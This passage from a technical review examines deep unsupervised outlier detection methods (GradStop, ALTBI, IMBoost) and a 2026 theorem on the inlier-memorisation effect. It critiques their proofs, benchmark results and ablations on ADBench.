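Theorem 4.1 gives a condition under which the average inlier loss falls faster than the average outlier loss in a single step. Let $R$ be the number of inliers divided by the number of outliers. Let $r_t$ be the length of the inliers' summed gradient at step $t$ divided by that of the outliers, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between the two sums. The inliers' lead grows if

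$$r_t > R\cos\theta_t+\sqrt{R^2\cos^2\theta_t+2R+1}.$$

The proof assumes that the gradients do not change too abruptly as the weights move and that the learning rate is small enough for both groups' losses to fall. It then bounds the fall in the inliers' loss from below and the fall in the outliers' loss from above, to determine when the lower bound exceeds the upper.

For a log with 950 honest purchases and 50 frauds, $R$ is 19. The table shows how the required ratio depends on the angle.

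| Angle between the summed gradients | The inliers' sum must be longer by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0° | 39 |
| 60° | 20.9 |
| 90° | 6.2 |
| 120° | 1.9 |

At small angles, a step that helps the inliers also helps the outliers, and each outlier gains a lot because there are so few of them. The inliers' lead is then guaranteed to grow only if their gradient is much larger than the outliers'. In the earlier example, where honest purchases had identical gradients and frauds had scattered ones, the summed gradients had lengths of 950 and 21. Their ratio of 45 meets the condition at any angle. If the frauds also resemble one another, the lengths are 950 and 150, and their ratio of 6.3 barely meets the condition at 90 degrees. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the lead can also grow at smaller ratios.

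GradStop's rule follows only loosely from the theorem. The ratio $r_t$ depends on the true groups, while the rule uses two sets of 20 rows. The ratio also depends on the number, length and cohesion of the gradients in each group, but the rule replaces it with the difference between two cohesions. The theorem and the rule also seem to treat the angle in opposite ways. Under the theorem, a wide angle makes it easier for the inliers' lead to grow, but the rule treats a wide angle in the first epochs as a reason not to train at all.

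### GradStop's results

Zhang and colleagues used the same 47 datasets as Huang and colleagues, cut the larger ones to 10,000 rows and reran the competing methods. The rank in the table is each method's average position among the ten compared, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with GradStop | 0.775 | 5.02 |
| Autoencoder with EntropyStop | 0.769 | 5.04 |
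| Isolation forest | 0.762 | 4.87 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.758 | 5.81 |
| ROBOD | 0.744 | 5.64 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.720 | 5.89 |

GradStop has the highest mean, but the isolation forest, which needs no stopping rule, has the best average rank. GradStop's lead over EntropyStop is small, and Zhang and colleagues ran EntropyStop with a patience of 20 and an $R_{\text{down}}$ of 0.001, far below the 100 and 0.1 that Huang and colleagues used. Neither team compared its rule with ODIM. ODIM's mean of 0.757 is not directly comparable with these figures because it covers one fewer table and uses different preprocessing and an average of ten models.

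When GradStop was tested without the rule that can return the untrained network, its mean AUROC was 0.760, almost the same as the plain autoencoder's 0.758. With the rule it was 0.775, so nearly all of the improvement came from tables on which GradStop returned the untrained network. Zhang and colleagues call this intriguing and leave the explanation to later work. An untrained autoencoder probably gives much the same output for every row, in which case its loss mainly measures how far a row lies from one fixed point. On many of these tables, that distance may identify the outliers better than a trained model does.

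Zhang and colleagues used the labels to compare settings, and the defaults also did best among those they tried. The AUROC averaged over groups of settings in the same grid was between 0.756 and 0.765, which is closer to what a user without labels can expect.

GradStop helped DeepSVDD most, raising its mean AUROC from 0.502, about chance, to 0.648, while EntropyStop raised it only to 0.510. With GradStop, RDP improved from 0.742 to 0.747 and a VAE from 0.746 to 0.747. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain on the VAE to its prior, which restricts the hidden vectors and so makes it harder for the model to fit outliers.

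Short training may be another reason. The 47 VAEs trained on all the rows at once for 100 epochs, so each received only 100 updates. Kim and colleagues' VAE still separated inliers from outliers in Cardio after 40 updates but no longer did by 500. The learning rates differ, so the counts are only a rough guide, but many of the 47 VAEs may not have reached the point where stopping would have helped.

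## 2024–2026: Widening the gap between inliers and outliers

Cho and colleagues changed the training to widen the gap between inliers and outliers, instead of using a stopping rule to find the best moment in unmodified training. They published the method, ALTBI (Adaptive Loss Truncation with Batch Increment), at the AAAI conference in 2025. A year later, Minseo Kang, Seunghwan Park and Dongha Kim introduced IMBoost in *Memorize Early, Then Query*, which added a small number of labels.

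### Fewer outliers, a clearer effect

ALTBI grew out of an experiment on PageBlocks, an ADBench table with 5,393 rows, 9.5% of them outliers. Cho and colleagues varied the share of outliers from 1% to 9%, trained a VAE for each share for 100 updates on batches of 128 rows, and used the per-sample loss as the outlier score. The fewer outliers the table contained, the more clearly the loss separated them from the inliers.

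This fits the gradient argument, since fewer outliers have a smaller summed gradient and pull the early updates less. AUROC does not depend on the number of outliers, so the measure itself cannot produce the trend. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a single table, and the AUROC at a 1% share is noisy with only about 50 outliers.

A training procedure can try to exclude outliers from the loss as it runs, since nobody can remove them from an unlabelled log in advance.

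### How ALTBI trains

1. Rescale every feature to between 0 and 1. The model is either an IWAE with two latent samples or a Glow. Glow was built for images, so each row has to be reshaped into a square.
2. Warm up with 10 ordinary updates on batches of 128 rows.
3. Make 80 more updates, with a batch 3% larger each time. At update $t$ of this phase the batch has $128\times1.03^{\,t-1}$ rows.
4. In each of these batches, drop the 8% of rows with the highest loss and train on the rest.
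5. Average each row's loss over updates 61 to 80. This average is the outlier score.

Step 4 replaces the usual average loss with a truncated one,

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{x}\ell(x)\,\mathbf 1[\ell(x)\le\tau]}{\sum_{x}\mathbf 1[\ell(x)\le\tau]},$$

where the sums run over the batch, the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for rows whose loss is at most the threshold $\tau$ and 0 for the others, and $\tau$ is the 92nd percentile of the batch's losses.

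At update 60 the batch has $128\times1.03^{59}\approx128\times5.72\approx732$ rows, and the method drops about 59 of them. By update 80 the batch has about 1,320 rows. All 90 updates together use about 42,400 rows, counting repeats, which is 23 passes through Cardio but only 15% of the card purchases in Fraud.

ALTBI has no stopping rule, because averaging over 20 updates makes the choice of any single update less important. It also uses only one model, while ODIM averages ten.

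The 8% is the same for every dataset, but the share of outliers varies. In 21 of the 57 ADBench datasets, more than 8% of the points are outliers, so some outliers stay in the loss even if the model ranks every row correctly. In SpamBase, where 39.9% of the rows are outliers, at least 34.7% of the remaining rows are outliers. In Fraud, only 0.17% of the purchases are fraudulent, so for every fraud the method drops, it also drops at least 45 honest purchases. These are the honest purchases the model fits worst, and leaving them out probably makes them harder to tell from frauds.

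### What Propositions 4.1 and 4.2 assume

Cho and colleagues support the method with two propositions. Write $L_{\text{in}}(\theta)$ and $L_{\text{out}}(\theta)$ for the average loss of inliers and outliers, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Assumption 4.1 states that there are constants $a_1<a_2$ and $a_3>0$ such that

$$a_1\le L_{\text{in}}(\theta)\le a_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_{\text{out}}(\theta)-L_{\text{in}}(\theta)\ge a_3 .$$

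The propositions assume that whenever the average inlier loss is in a certain range, the outliers' average loss is higher by a fixed margin. They therefore assume the inlier-memorisation effect rather than derive it. The assumption covers every setting of the weights that puts the inlier loss in that range, so it excludes any model that has fitted the outliers first.

Proposition 4.1 considers one update with the threshold $\tau$ set at the average inlier loss. It assumes that this loss is between $a_1$ and $a_2\gamma^{-(t-1)}$, where $\gamma$ is the growth factor of the batch. Then, with high probability, the truncated loss keeps at least $c_1n_t$ inliers and at most $c_2n_0$ outliers, where $n_t$ is the current batch size, $n_0$ is the initial batch size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The lower bound on inliers grows with the batch while the upper bound on outliers is fixed, so the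 bound on the outliers' share shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ at every update.

Proposition 4.2 bounds the average inlier loss after update $t$ by $a_2\gamma^{-t}$, given a suitable learning rate. This is the upper limit that Proposition 4.1 needs for the next update, so the two propositions can be applied in turn until the limit reaches $a_1$. With $\gamma=1.03$, they cover all 80 updates only if $a_2$ is more than ten times $a_1$.

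The proposition's limit on outliers is too loose to show that truncation removes any of them. The proof uses a lemma stating that the probability that an outlier's loss lies below the average inlier loss is at most $2L_{\text{in}}/(a_1a_3)$. Since $L_{\text{in}}$ is at least $a_1$ and $a_3$ is below 1, this bound is always more than 2, so it places no restriction on the probability. Carrying it through the proof makes the limit $c_2n_0$ larger than the number of outliers in the whole batch. The proof of Proposition 4.2 needs a learning rate between a lower and an upper limit, but does not show that the lower limit is below the upper one.

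The theory uses the average inlier loss, but this is unknown without labels, so in practice the method uses the 92nd percentile.

The better evidence for truncation is empirical. Cho and colleagues found that the share of outliers among the rows kept in the loss tended to fall during training on Cardio and Shuttle. On Ionosphere, Letter, Vowels and Magic.gamma, they compared a VAE with and without truncation and a growing batch size. In this comparison, they dropped 10% of each batch and enlarged the batch by 10% per update. The AUROC was higher and fluctuated less with the two techniques.

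### ALTBI's results

Cho and colleagues tested ALTBI on all 57 ADBench datasets. They ran ALTBI and ODIM themselves and took the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced DTE. PR is again the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean PR |
|---|---|---|
| ALTBI with IWAE | 0.762 | 0.348 |
| ALTBI with Glow | 0.753 | 0.336 |
| ODIM | 0.748 | 0.368 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.748 | 0.337 |
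| Isolation forest | 0.737 | 0.336 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.728 | 0.308 |

ALTBI has the highest mean AUROC with either IWAE or Glow, but ODIM is ahead on PR. The AUROCs that Kim and colleagues published for ODIM average about 0.754 over the same datasets, slightly higher than in this rerun. Compared with that average, ALTBI leads by 0.008 with IWAE and does not lead with Glow.

Glow and the IWAE suit different data. Glow did much better on Annthyroid (0.864 against 0.642) and Letter (0.906 against 0.744), and the IWAE on the MNIST features (0.866 against 0.545) and the FashionMNIST features (0.879 against 0.631). Cho and colleagues prefer the IWAE, which also takes less computation to train.

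They also trained ALTBI on clean sets containing 70% of the inliers and tested it on the remaining inliers and the outliers. Its mean AUROC was 0.794, close to 0.815 for the best version of DTE and 0.809 for nearest neighbours. On PR it scored 0.440, far behind their 0.571 and 0.562. A clean set has no outliers, so truncation can only remove inliers.

### Which parts of ALTBI matter

Truncation helps a little. The table gives the mean AUROC over ADBench when the method drops different shares of each batch.

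| Share dropped | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.759 |

The score rises as the share of samples dropped increases to 8%, then falls, presumably because the method starts to discard too many useful inliers. Dropping nothing lowers the score by 0.007, half of ALTBI's lead over the rerun of ODIM. The other half must come from the remaining differences, such as averaging over updates.

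Growing the batch makes almost no difference to the average AUROC, which was 0.761 with a constant batch of 128 rows and between 0.760 and 0.762 with growth of up to 10% per update. If it helps at all, it does so by making training steadier.

The number of latent samples also matters little. The AUROC was 0.760 with one sample, 0.762 with two and 0.758 with 50, whereas ODIM had gained a great deal from using 50. The learning rate matters most. The AUROC was 0.762 at the default rate of 0.001, but 0.712 at 0.0001 and 0.744 at 0.0025. ALTBI trains for a fixed number of updates, so a learning rate that is too low or too high probably puts the averaging window at the wrong stage of training.

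The paper's main text gives that window as updates 61 to 80, but its appendix gives it as 71 to 90. In the appendix's comparison, the two windows have mean AUROCs of 0.760 and 0.762 respectively, a difference too small to matter. However, Cho and colleagues chose all the settings by their scores on the same datasets they used for the main results, which favours ALTBI slightly.

Truncation seems to help more under differential privacy. The usual private training method limits the size of each row's gradient and adds random noise. A row that truncation excludes from the loss has a gradient of zero, so the noise obscures less of what the model learns from the inliers. Cho and colleagues used 20 tabular datasets to compare ALTBI with a version that had neither truncation nor a growing batch. According to their results table, privacy lowered ALTBI's mean AUROC from 0.759 to 0.729 and the other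 version's from 0.750 to 0.651. Their text pairs the same four numbers differently, but ALTBI's AUROC still falls less.

### Outliers that are too close or too dense

ALTBI can only strengthen an effect that is already present. Kang and colleagues name two cases in which an unsupervised method of this kind struggles. The first is when the outliers lie close to the inliers and the unlabelled data contain nothing to distinguish them. The second is when the outliers are packed more densely than the inliers. The outliers' gradients are then more closely aligned than the inliers', so the model may fit the outliers first, which reverses the effect. The risk is greatest when all the outliers lie at a single point, as they might if a faulty sensor kept recording the same wrong value.

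Truncation would do harm in the reversed case, because the rows with the highest loss would be inliers, and ALTBI would drop them and train on the outliers.

Kang and colleagues describe these cases as limitations but do not measure them separately. Dense outliers do not always cause a reversal. ALTBI reached an AUROC of 0.996 on Http, whose outliers probably lie very close together. Those outliers make up only 0.39% of the table, so even if their gradients agree perfectly, their combined effect may be too small to steer the early updates.

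### IMBoost's two phases

IMBoost addresses both cases with active learning, which means choosing points for labelling during training. The method selects a few points, and someone who can tell inliers from outliers, such as a fraud investigator, labels them.

In the first phase, the warm-up, the model is an IWAE and trains much as in ALTBI. It makes 10 ordinary updates and then 40 with the truncated loss and the growing batch. In the second phase, which Kang and colleagues call polarisation, there are five rounds of labelling. The model keeps training on unlabelled batches, and the labelled points enter the loss as well:

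$$\hat R(\theta)=\hat L(\theta)+\lambda_1\hat R_{\text{in}}(\theta)-\lambda_2\hat R_{\text{out}}(\theta).$$

Here $\hat L$ is the truncated loss on the unlabelled batch, and $\hat R_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{out}}$ are the average losses of the labelled inliers and labelled outliers. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss of the labelled outliers while lowering the other two. The weights are $\lambda_1=2$ and $\lambda_2=1$.

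The labels also improve the truncation. The threshold becomes a weighted average of the 92nd percentile of the losses (60%) and the mean loss of the labelled inliers (40%), which moves it towards the theoretical value.

Kang and colleagues argue against skipping the 40 truncated updates and labelling as soon as the effect appears, because many outliers are still in the truncated loss at that stage and training on it lowers their loss too. They observed this on PageBlocks and Thyroid, where the outliers' average loss fell during the warm-up and rose only in the second phase. A larger $\lambda_2$ could offset the fall, but it might also raise the inliers' loss.

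They also prove that, with a suitable learning rate and weights, each update in the second phase lowers the average inlier loss and raises the average outlier loss. The proof reuses Assumption 4.1 and the lemma with the limit above 2. It also assumes that the gradients of the two average losses point in partly opposite directions, so that a small step that lowers the inliers' loss as fast as possible raises the outliers' loss. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The proof also treats the labelled points as random draws from each group and lets the weights shrink over time, while in practice the method selects the points deliberately and keeps the weights constant.

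### Why the outliers need an upper bound

An IWAE computes only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. This is harmless for inliers, because raising the bound also raises the minimum value the likelihood can take. For outliers, the aim is to reduce the likelihood, and lowering the bound does not ensure that. The encoder could become worse at estimating hidden vectors, which would lower the bound but leave the likelihood as high as before. The loss also has no upper limit, and Kang and colleagues warn that maximising it directly can make training unstable.

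They therefore use an upper bound for the labelled outliers, the $\chi$ upper bound (CUBO), which dates from 2017:

$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\le\;\tfrac12\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The fraction is the same as in the IWAE, and its average is $p_\theta(x)$. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so half the logarithm of the fraction's average square is at least $\log p_\theta(x)$.

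Suppose the fraction is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The likelihood is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The VAE's lower bound is −1.20. The upper bound is half the logarithm of $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$, which is −0.45. If training pushes the upper bound down to −3, the log-likelihood must be −3 or lower.

### Which points to label

Kang and colleagues compared three ways to choose the points. The first picks them at random. The second picks half from the lowest losses and half from the highest. The third fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the losses, as ODIM's stopping rule does, and picks the most ambiguous points, those whose probability of belonging to the low-loss group is closest to 0.4. To reduce noise, the second and third use losses averaged over the last 10 updates.

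The table gives the mean AUROC on test data after the first, third and fifth rounds.

| Choice of points | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.796 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
| Lowest and highest losses | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| Ambiguous losses | 0.785 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Labelling the points with extreme losses helps least, probably because the model already ranks most of them correctly. Labelling ambiguous points gives the best final result, but random points score only 0.008 lower, well within the reported standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. Having labels seems to matter more than which points are labelled. Random selection did best in the first round, so Kang and colleagues also tried labelling random points in that round and ambiguous ones afterwards, which gave 0.840.

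### IMBoost's results

The label budget is 1% of each dataset over five rounds, though the paper does not make clear whether the 1% covers each round or all five. For datasets with fewer than 500 points, the method uses six labels per round, or 30 in all. Hepatitis, one of the smallest, has 80 rows, 56 of them in the training set, so more than half of the training rows get a label.

Kang and colleagues split each of the 57 ADBench datasets into 70% training data and 30% test data and ran the competing methods with labels too. IMBoost's mean test AUROC was 0.847, nearly 5% ahead of the next best method, XGBOD, which trains a classifier on the data together with the scores of unsupervised detectors, here with randomly chosen labels. The best DeepSVDD-based method reached 0.780. IMBoost's lead over that method was smaller on average precision, at 0.547 against 0.519. IMBoost took 4,484 seconds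 for one run over all the datasets, compared with about 6,900 for the two DeepSVDD variants they timed.

These scores are not comparable with those of ODIM, ALTBI or the stopping rules, which use no labels. The test data also differ, since Cho and colleagues scored ALTBI on its training data. The increase from 0.762 to 0.847 therefore does not measure an improvement in unsupervised detection.

In the ablations, removing the term for labelled outliers lowered the mean AUROC to 0.758, about the level of ALTBI, and removing the term for labelled inliers lowered it to 0.685. Raising the loss of a few outliers probably raises it for similar inliers too, unless labelled inliers keep it low. Too much weight on the outliers also lowered the AUROC, to 0.725 at $\lambda_2=10$.

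Labels help most where the likelihood carries little information. On the Imdb film reviews, ALTBI scored 0.528, barely above chance, while IMBoost reached 0.833 on its training data. The reviews that ADBench marks as outliers are evidently not unusual in a way that a density model detects, but a model given labelled examples can learn what distinguishes them. For the card issuer, labelling depends on whether an investigator has time to check the purchases, and 1% of the Fraud training data is about 2,000 purchases.

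### Tests by other groups

Independent tests of ALTBI and IMBoost are hard to find. *UniOD* (2025) compares its detector with 17 others on ADBench, and *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compares its own with 16 on the 47 ADBench tables. Both comparisons omit ALTBI and IMBoost, and the second also omits ODIM. The theoretical work by Kim and Kim builds on existing methods of this kind, but Dongha Kim is also an author of ODIM, ALTBI and IMBoost.

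*MacrOData* (2026) suggests that the outliers in many ADBench datasets probably resemble Gaussian noise. This would explain why three very different detectors all do well on the benchmark: a version of DTE, plain nearest neighbours, and a network pretrained only on synthetic data. Scattered noise is easy to detect through the inlier-memorisation effect because the outliers have little in common for a model to learn. If ADBench consists largely of such outliers, a high average score on it is weak evidence that a detector can find the close or densely packed outliers that Kang and colleagues identify as the hard cases.

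## 2026: A theorem on when the effect appears and how long it lasts

The theory in the ODIM paper covers only the first update, and the theory in the ALTBI and IMBoost papers assumes the inlier-memorisation effect. In June 2026, Kim and Kim tried to derive the effect for a small autoencoder. Their Theorem 3.1 describes an interval of training steps in which every inlier has a lower reconstruction error than every outlier that lies far enough away. It also relates the interval's length to the shape of the data and the starting weights. Simulations support most of these relations, but some of the proof's conditions contradict one another.

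### Clusters and displaced points

Kim and Kim assume that the data form clusters and write each row as

$$x_i=\mu_{g(i)}+\xi_i+o_i .$$

Here $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the centre of row $i$'s cluster, $\xi_i$ is a small variation around that centre, and $o_i$ is an extra displacement that only outliers have. For the card issuer, the clusters might be kinds of purchase, such as groceries, fuel and hotel stays. A fraud is then a purchase that differs from the usual purchases of its kind.

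In the theorem, the spread $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest variation $\xi_i$ of any row in such a dataset, and the separation $\delta$ is the distance between the two closest centres. The outlier share $\rho$ is an upper limit on the fraction of outliers in any one cluster, and $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the sizes of the smallest and largest clusters. Rescaling keeps the length of every row at 1 or less.

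An outlier is "well-separated" if its displacement is longer than $\delta+2\varepsilon_c$, the maximum distance between two inliers from the closest pair of clusters. For example, if the closest centres are $\delta=0.5$ apart and the spread is $\varepsilon_c=0.05$, the displacement must exceed 0.6.

### Theorem 3.1

The model is an autoencoder with one hidden layer,

$$F_W(x)=A\,\phi(Wx).$$

The encoder multiplies the row by a matrix $W$ and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each resulting number. The decoder multiplies the results by a matrix $A$. Training keeps $A$ at its starting values and adjusts $W$ by gradient descent on the squared reconstruction errors of all rows.

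According to the theorem, there are two training steps $T_1<T_2$ such that at every step between them, for every inlier $j$ and every well-separated outlier $i$,

$$\lVert x_j-F_W(x_j)\rVert^2<\lVert x_i-F_W(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

If all the outliers are well-separated, the AUROC is 1 throughout the interval. The two steps depend on the data and the starting weights as follows.

| Change | Effect on the interval |
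|---|---|
| The smallest cluster is larger | starts earlier, ends later |
| The largest cluster is larger | ends earlier |
| The clusters are more spread out | ends earlier |
| The centres are further apart | ends later |
| Each cluster contains more outliers | ends earlier |
| The starting weights already reconstruct the centres well | ends later |

A greater distance between the centres lengthens the interval, but it also raises the displacement an outlier needs to count as well-separated. Tighter clusters lengthen the interval and lower that displacement. The dependence on the outlier share agrees with the PageBlocks experiment by Cho and colleagues, in which the effect was clearer when the table contained fewer outliers.

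The guarantee ends at step $T_2$, but the proof does not show that the model fits the outliers after that. It therefore does not explain the overlap that Kim and colleagues saw in Cardio after 500 updates.

### Errors that shrink at different speeds

Gradient descent reduces some parts of the error faster than others. Near any given weights, one can split the error into components, and each step multiplies a component by $1-\eta s^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$, a singular value, measures how strongly the weights influence that component. For example, if each step multiplies one component by 0.9 and another by 0.999, the first shrinks much faster.

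| Steps | Left of the fast component | Left of the slow component |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 500 | practically nothing | 61% |
| 5,000 | practically nothing | 0.7% |

If the inliers' errors consist mainly of the fast component and the outliers' errors mainly of the slow one, the loss separates the two groups after 50 steps. After 5,000 steps, both groups' errors are close to zero.

Kim and Kim took the structure of their proof from *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019), which studies classifiers trained with some wrong labels. The inputs form tight clusters, each with one correct label. Gradient descent quickly corrects an error shared by a whole cluster, because every point in the cluster pushes the weights the same way. It is slow to fit a wrong label, because the network has to give that point a different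 output from its near-identical neighbours. Li and colleagues prove that a network stopped early predicts the correct labels even for the mislabelled points. They also prove that the closer a mislabelled point is to a correctly labelled one, the further the weights must move from their starting values to fit the wrong label.

Li and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that real networks have this mixture of speeds. For 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest. When they gave random labels to 30% of the images and stopped training early, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images were roughly separable. With 50% random labels, the losses overlapped more.

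### The proof

The proof begins with a simplified training run. Kim and Kim replace each row's input with the centre of its cluster but still train the network to reproduce the original row. All rows in a cluster then have the same input, so the network must give them all the same output.

Suppose a cluster has 20 purchases with a single feature, of which 19 have the value 0.3 and one, a fraud, has the value 0.9. The output that minimises the squared error is the average, 0.33. The honest purchases then have an error of 0.03 and the fraud has an error of 0.57. More training cannot reduce the fraud's error, because moving the output closer to 0.9 would add more squared error on the other 19 than it would remove on the fraud.

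In general, the simplified run splits the error into an average for each cluster and the differences between rows in the same cluster. Training never changes the differences. The averages shrink at a rate of at least $\eta\alpha^2$, where $\alpha^2$ is proportional to the size of the smallest cluster, and this gives the start of the interval:

$$T_1=\frac{2}{\eta\alpha^2}\log\frac{\widehat R_0}{\varepsilon_c+\rho\varepsilon_o}.$$

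The numerator $\widehat R_0$ is a bound on the starting error, and $\varepsilon_o$ is the largest displacement of any outlier.

The learning rate $\eta$ also has an upper limit, which falls as the largest cluster grows. At the highest permitted rate, the bound on $T_1$ increases at least as fast as the square of $n_{\max}/n_{\min}$, ignoring the logarithm. If the largest cluster is 27 times the size of the smallest, the guarantee would start at least 729 times later than with equal clusters. The theorem describes $T_1$ as depending on the smallest cluster, which leaves out this effect of the largest.

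Next, Kim and Kim compare the simplified run with the real one. The inputs differ slightly, so the weights drift apart, and the bound on this drift grows exponentially with the number of steps. $T_2$ is the last step at which the bound is still tight enough. The appendix assumes that the bound is still tight enough at $T_1$, so it does not prove that every dataset of this kind has such an interval.

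In the final part, the network's output for every row is close to the centre of its cluster. An inlier is near its centre, so its error is small, while an outlier's error is about the distance it has been displaced from its centre. With a separation of 0.5 and a spread of 0.05, the proof shows that every inlier's error is below 0.3 and every well-separated outlier's error is above 0.3.

### Conditions that contradict one another

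No dataset that contains a well-separated outlier can meet all the conditions of this proof. Let $\ell$ be the proof's limit on how far the network's output can move when its input moves by 1, and write $\nu=\varepsilon_c+\rho\varepsilon_o$. By step $T_1$ the simplified run reproduces every centre to within $2\nu$. The outputs for the two closest centres must therefore be at least $\delta-4\nu$ apart, which requires

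$$\ell\,\delta\ge\delta-4\nu .$$

The proof also limits how far an outlier's output can be from the output for its centre. This limit is at least $\ell\varepsilon_o$, and the theorem assumes that

$$\delta>2\ell\varepsilon_o+4\nu .$$

A well-separated outlier has a displacement longer than $\delta$, so $\varepsilon_o>\delta$. Then $\delta>2\ell\delta+4\nu\ge 2\delta-4\nu$, so $4\nu>\delta$, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that $\delta>4\nu$.

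The network must respond strongly enough to tell two centres apart. The proof also requires the same network to respond only weakly to an outlier that is further from its centre than the two centres are from each other. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because a wrong label changes the target but not the input. An autoencoder's input is also its target, so an outlier's displacement changes both.

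Theorem 3.1 as proved therefore applies to no actual outlier. The contradiction comes from the bounds and is not evidence against the effect. A sharper bound on the response to distant inputs might fix the proof, for example when the activation functions flatten out. Until then, the calculation for the simplified run shows a mechanism, but evidence about real training has to come from experiments.

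The theorem would be narrow even with that repair:

- It concerns reconstruction error and not likelihood. Kim and Kim leave VAEs, normalising flows and diffusion models to future work, so the models that produced the original observation are outside it.
- Practical autoencoders train the encoder and decoder together, while here the decoder is fixed.
- Kim and Kim write that they place no restriction on the number of hidden units. However, they assume that training $W$ can move the output at each centre in any direction. With a fixed decoder, this is possible only if the hidden layer has at least as many units as the data have features. Ordinary autoencoders, which compress their input, do not meet this condition.

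### Simulations

Kim and Kim tested the predicted relations on artificial data with two features. They generated 2,000 points around three centres at least 16 units apart, with 5% outliers except when they varied that share. They trained an autoencoder with 32 hidden units for 1,000 epochs, or 4,000 updates. They defined the window as the longest unbroken run of epochs with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

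| Property varied | Value | Window in epochs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the clusters | 1.0 | 372 | 0.975 |
| Spread of the clusters | 4.0 | 193 | 0.944 |
| Largest to smallest cluster | 1 to 1 | 596 | not stated |
| Largest to smallest cluster | 27 to 1 | 462 | not stated |
| Share of outliers | 3% | 391 | 0.968 |
| Share of outliers | 25% | 94 | 0.929 |

All three results go in the predicted direction. The share of outliers has the largest effect, and the window is about four times as long at 3% outliers as at 25%. The highest AUROC also rises as the share falls, which the theorem does not predict.

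The window lengths are harder to interpret. With equal clusters and 5% outliers, the window was 372 epochs at a spread of 1.0 but 596 at a spread of 1.5, although a wider spread should shorten it. The two figures come from different experiments, so some other difference, perhaps in the positions of the centres, must have outweighed the effect of the spread.

For the starting weights, Kim and Kim drew three sets at random and measured how badly each reconstructed the cluster centres.

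| Starting error on the centres | Window starts (epoch) | Window ends (epoch) | Length | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 37 | 509 | 472 | 0.961 |
| 0.55 | 56 | 433 | 377 | 0.962 |
| 0.60 | 94 | 456 | 362 | 0.964 |

Better starting weights gave a longer window, mostly because the window opened earlier, which the theorem does not predict. The theorem's prediction is about when the window ends, and the end times did not consistently follow the quality of the weights, since the window ended later with the worst weights than with the middle set. Three sets of weights are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

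The simulations also differ from the theorem's setting. They train both the encoder and the decoder, and they use the Adam optimiser on batches of 500 rows instead of plain gradient descent. Their outliers need to be only 10 units from every centre, whereas the theorem's definition requires a displacement of more than 16. The simulations support the general picture of tight clusters and few outliers, but under conditions that the proof does not cover.

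### Compact embeddings and averaged weights

An analyst cannot change the share of outliers or the sizes of the clusters, but can choose how to represent the data and where to start training. Kim and Kim made a recommendation about each choice and tested both recommendations on ODIM and ALTBI.

The first recommendation is to replace the raw data with embeddings from a pretrained network, which may tighten the clusters by removing irrelevant variation. For images they used a vision transformer (ViT). For tables they used TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions on small tables. TabPFN needs a column to predict, so they gave it the first column as the target and the others as inputs. They used it on only 11 of the 47 tables because it does not scale to large ones.

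The results were clearest on images. Each dataset has ten classes, and the table gives the mean AUROC with each class in turn used as the inliers. The versions with embeddings also use the averaged starting weights described below, but these weights made almost no difference on images.

| Method and input | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTBI, pixels | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.592 |
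| ALTBI, embeddings | 0.888 | 0.920 | 0.581 |
| ODIM, pixels | 0.578 | 0.893 | 0.577 |
| ODIM, embeddings | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.579 |

The pixel results add to ODIM's original image tests, which used only embeddings. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a model trained on pixels barely ranks the outliers above the inliers. Kim and Kim suggest that backgrounds dominate the distances between raw photographs and that embeddings suppress the backgrounds. On SVHN, embeddings helped neither method, which Kim and Kim attribute to the embeddings not forming compact enough clusters of house numbers.

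On tabular data, the embeddings helped on some datasets and hurt on others. With ALTBI, the AUROC rose from 0.512 to 0.670 on SpamBase and from 0.526 to 0.601 on ALOI, but fell from 0.882 to 0.807 on PageBlocks and from 0.814 to 0.763 on Mammography. With ODIM, it fell from 0.981 to 0.709 on Shuttle. An analyst without labels would not know in advance whether the embeddings would help or hurt.

The second recommendation is to average the weights at the start of training. During the first 50 updates, Kim and Kim keep a running average,

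$$\bar W_t=0.999\,\bar W_{t-1}+0.001\,W_t ,$$

and then start the main training run from $\bar W_{50}$. They argue that outliers push the weights in irregular directions, which averaging suppresses, while the inliers push consistently.

However, the average changes very little in 50 updates. If it starts from the random initial weights, as is usual, those weights still make up $0.999^{50}$, or 95%, of the result. If the weights move steadily during the 50 updates, the average covers only about 2.5% of the distance they move. An average this close to the random weights seems unlikely to contain much of the inliers' structure.

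Kim and Kim applied both recommendations across all 57 ADBench datasets. The original methods already use embeddings for images and text, so the only changes are the averaged start and, on some tables, TabPFN.

| Method | Measure | Original | Averaged start | Averaged start and TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTBI | AUROC | 0.757 | 0.762 | 0.766 |
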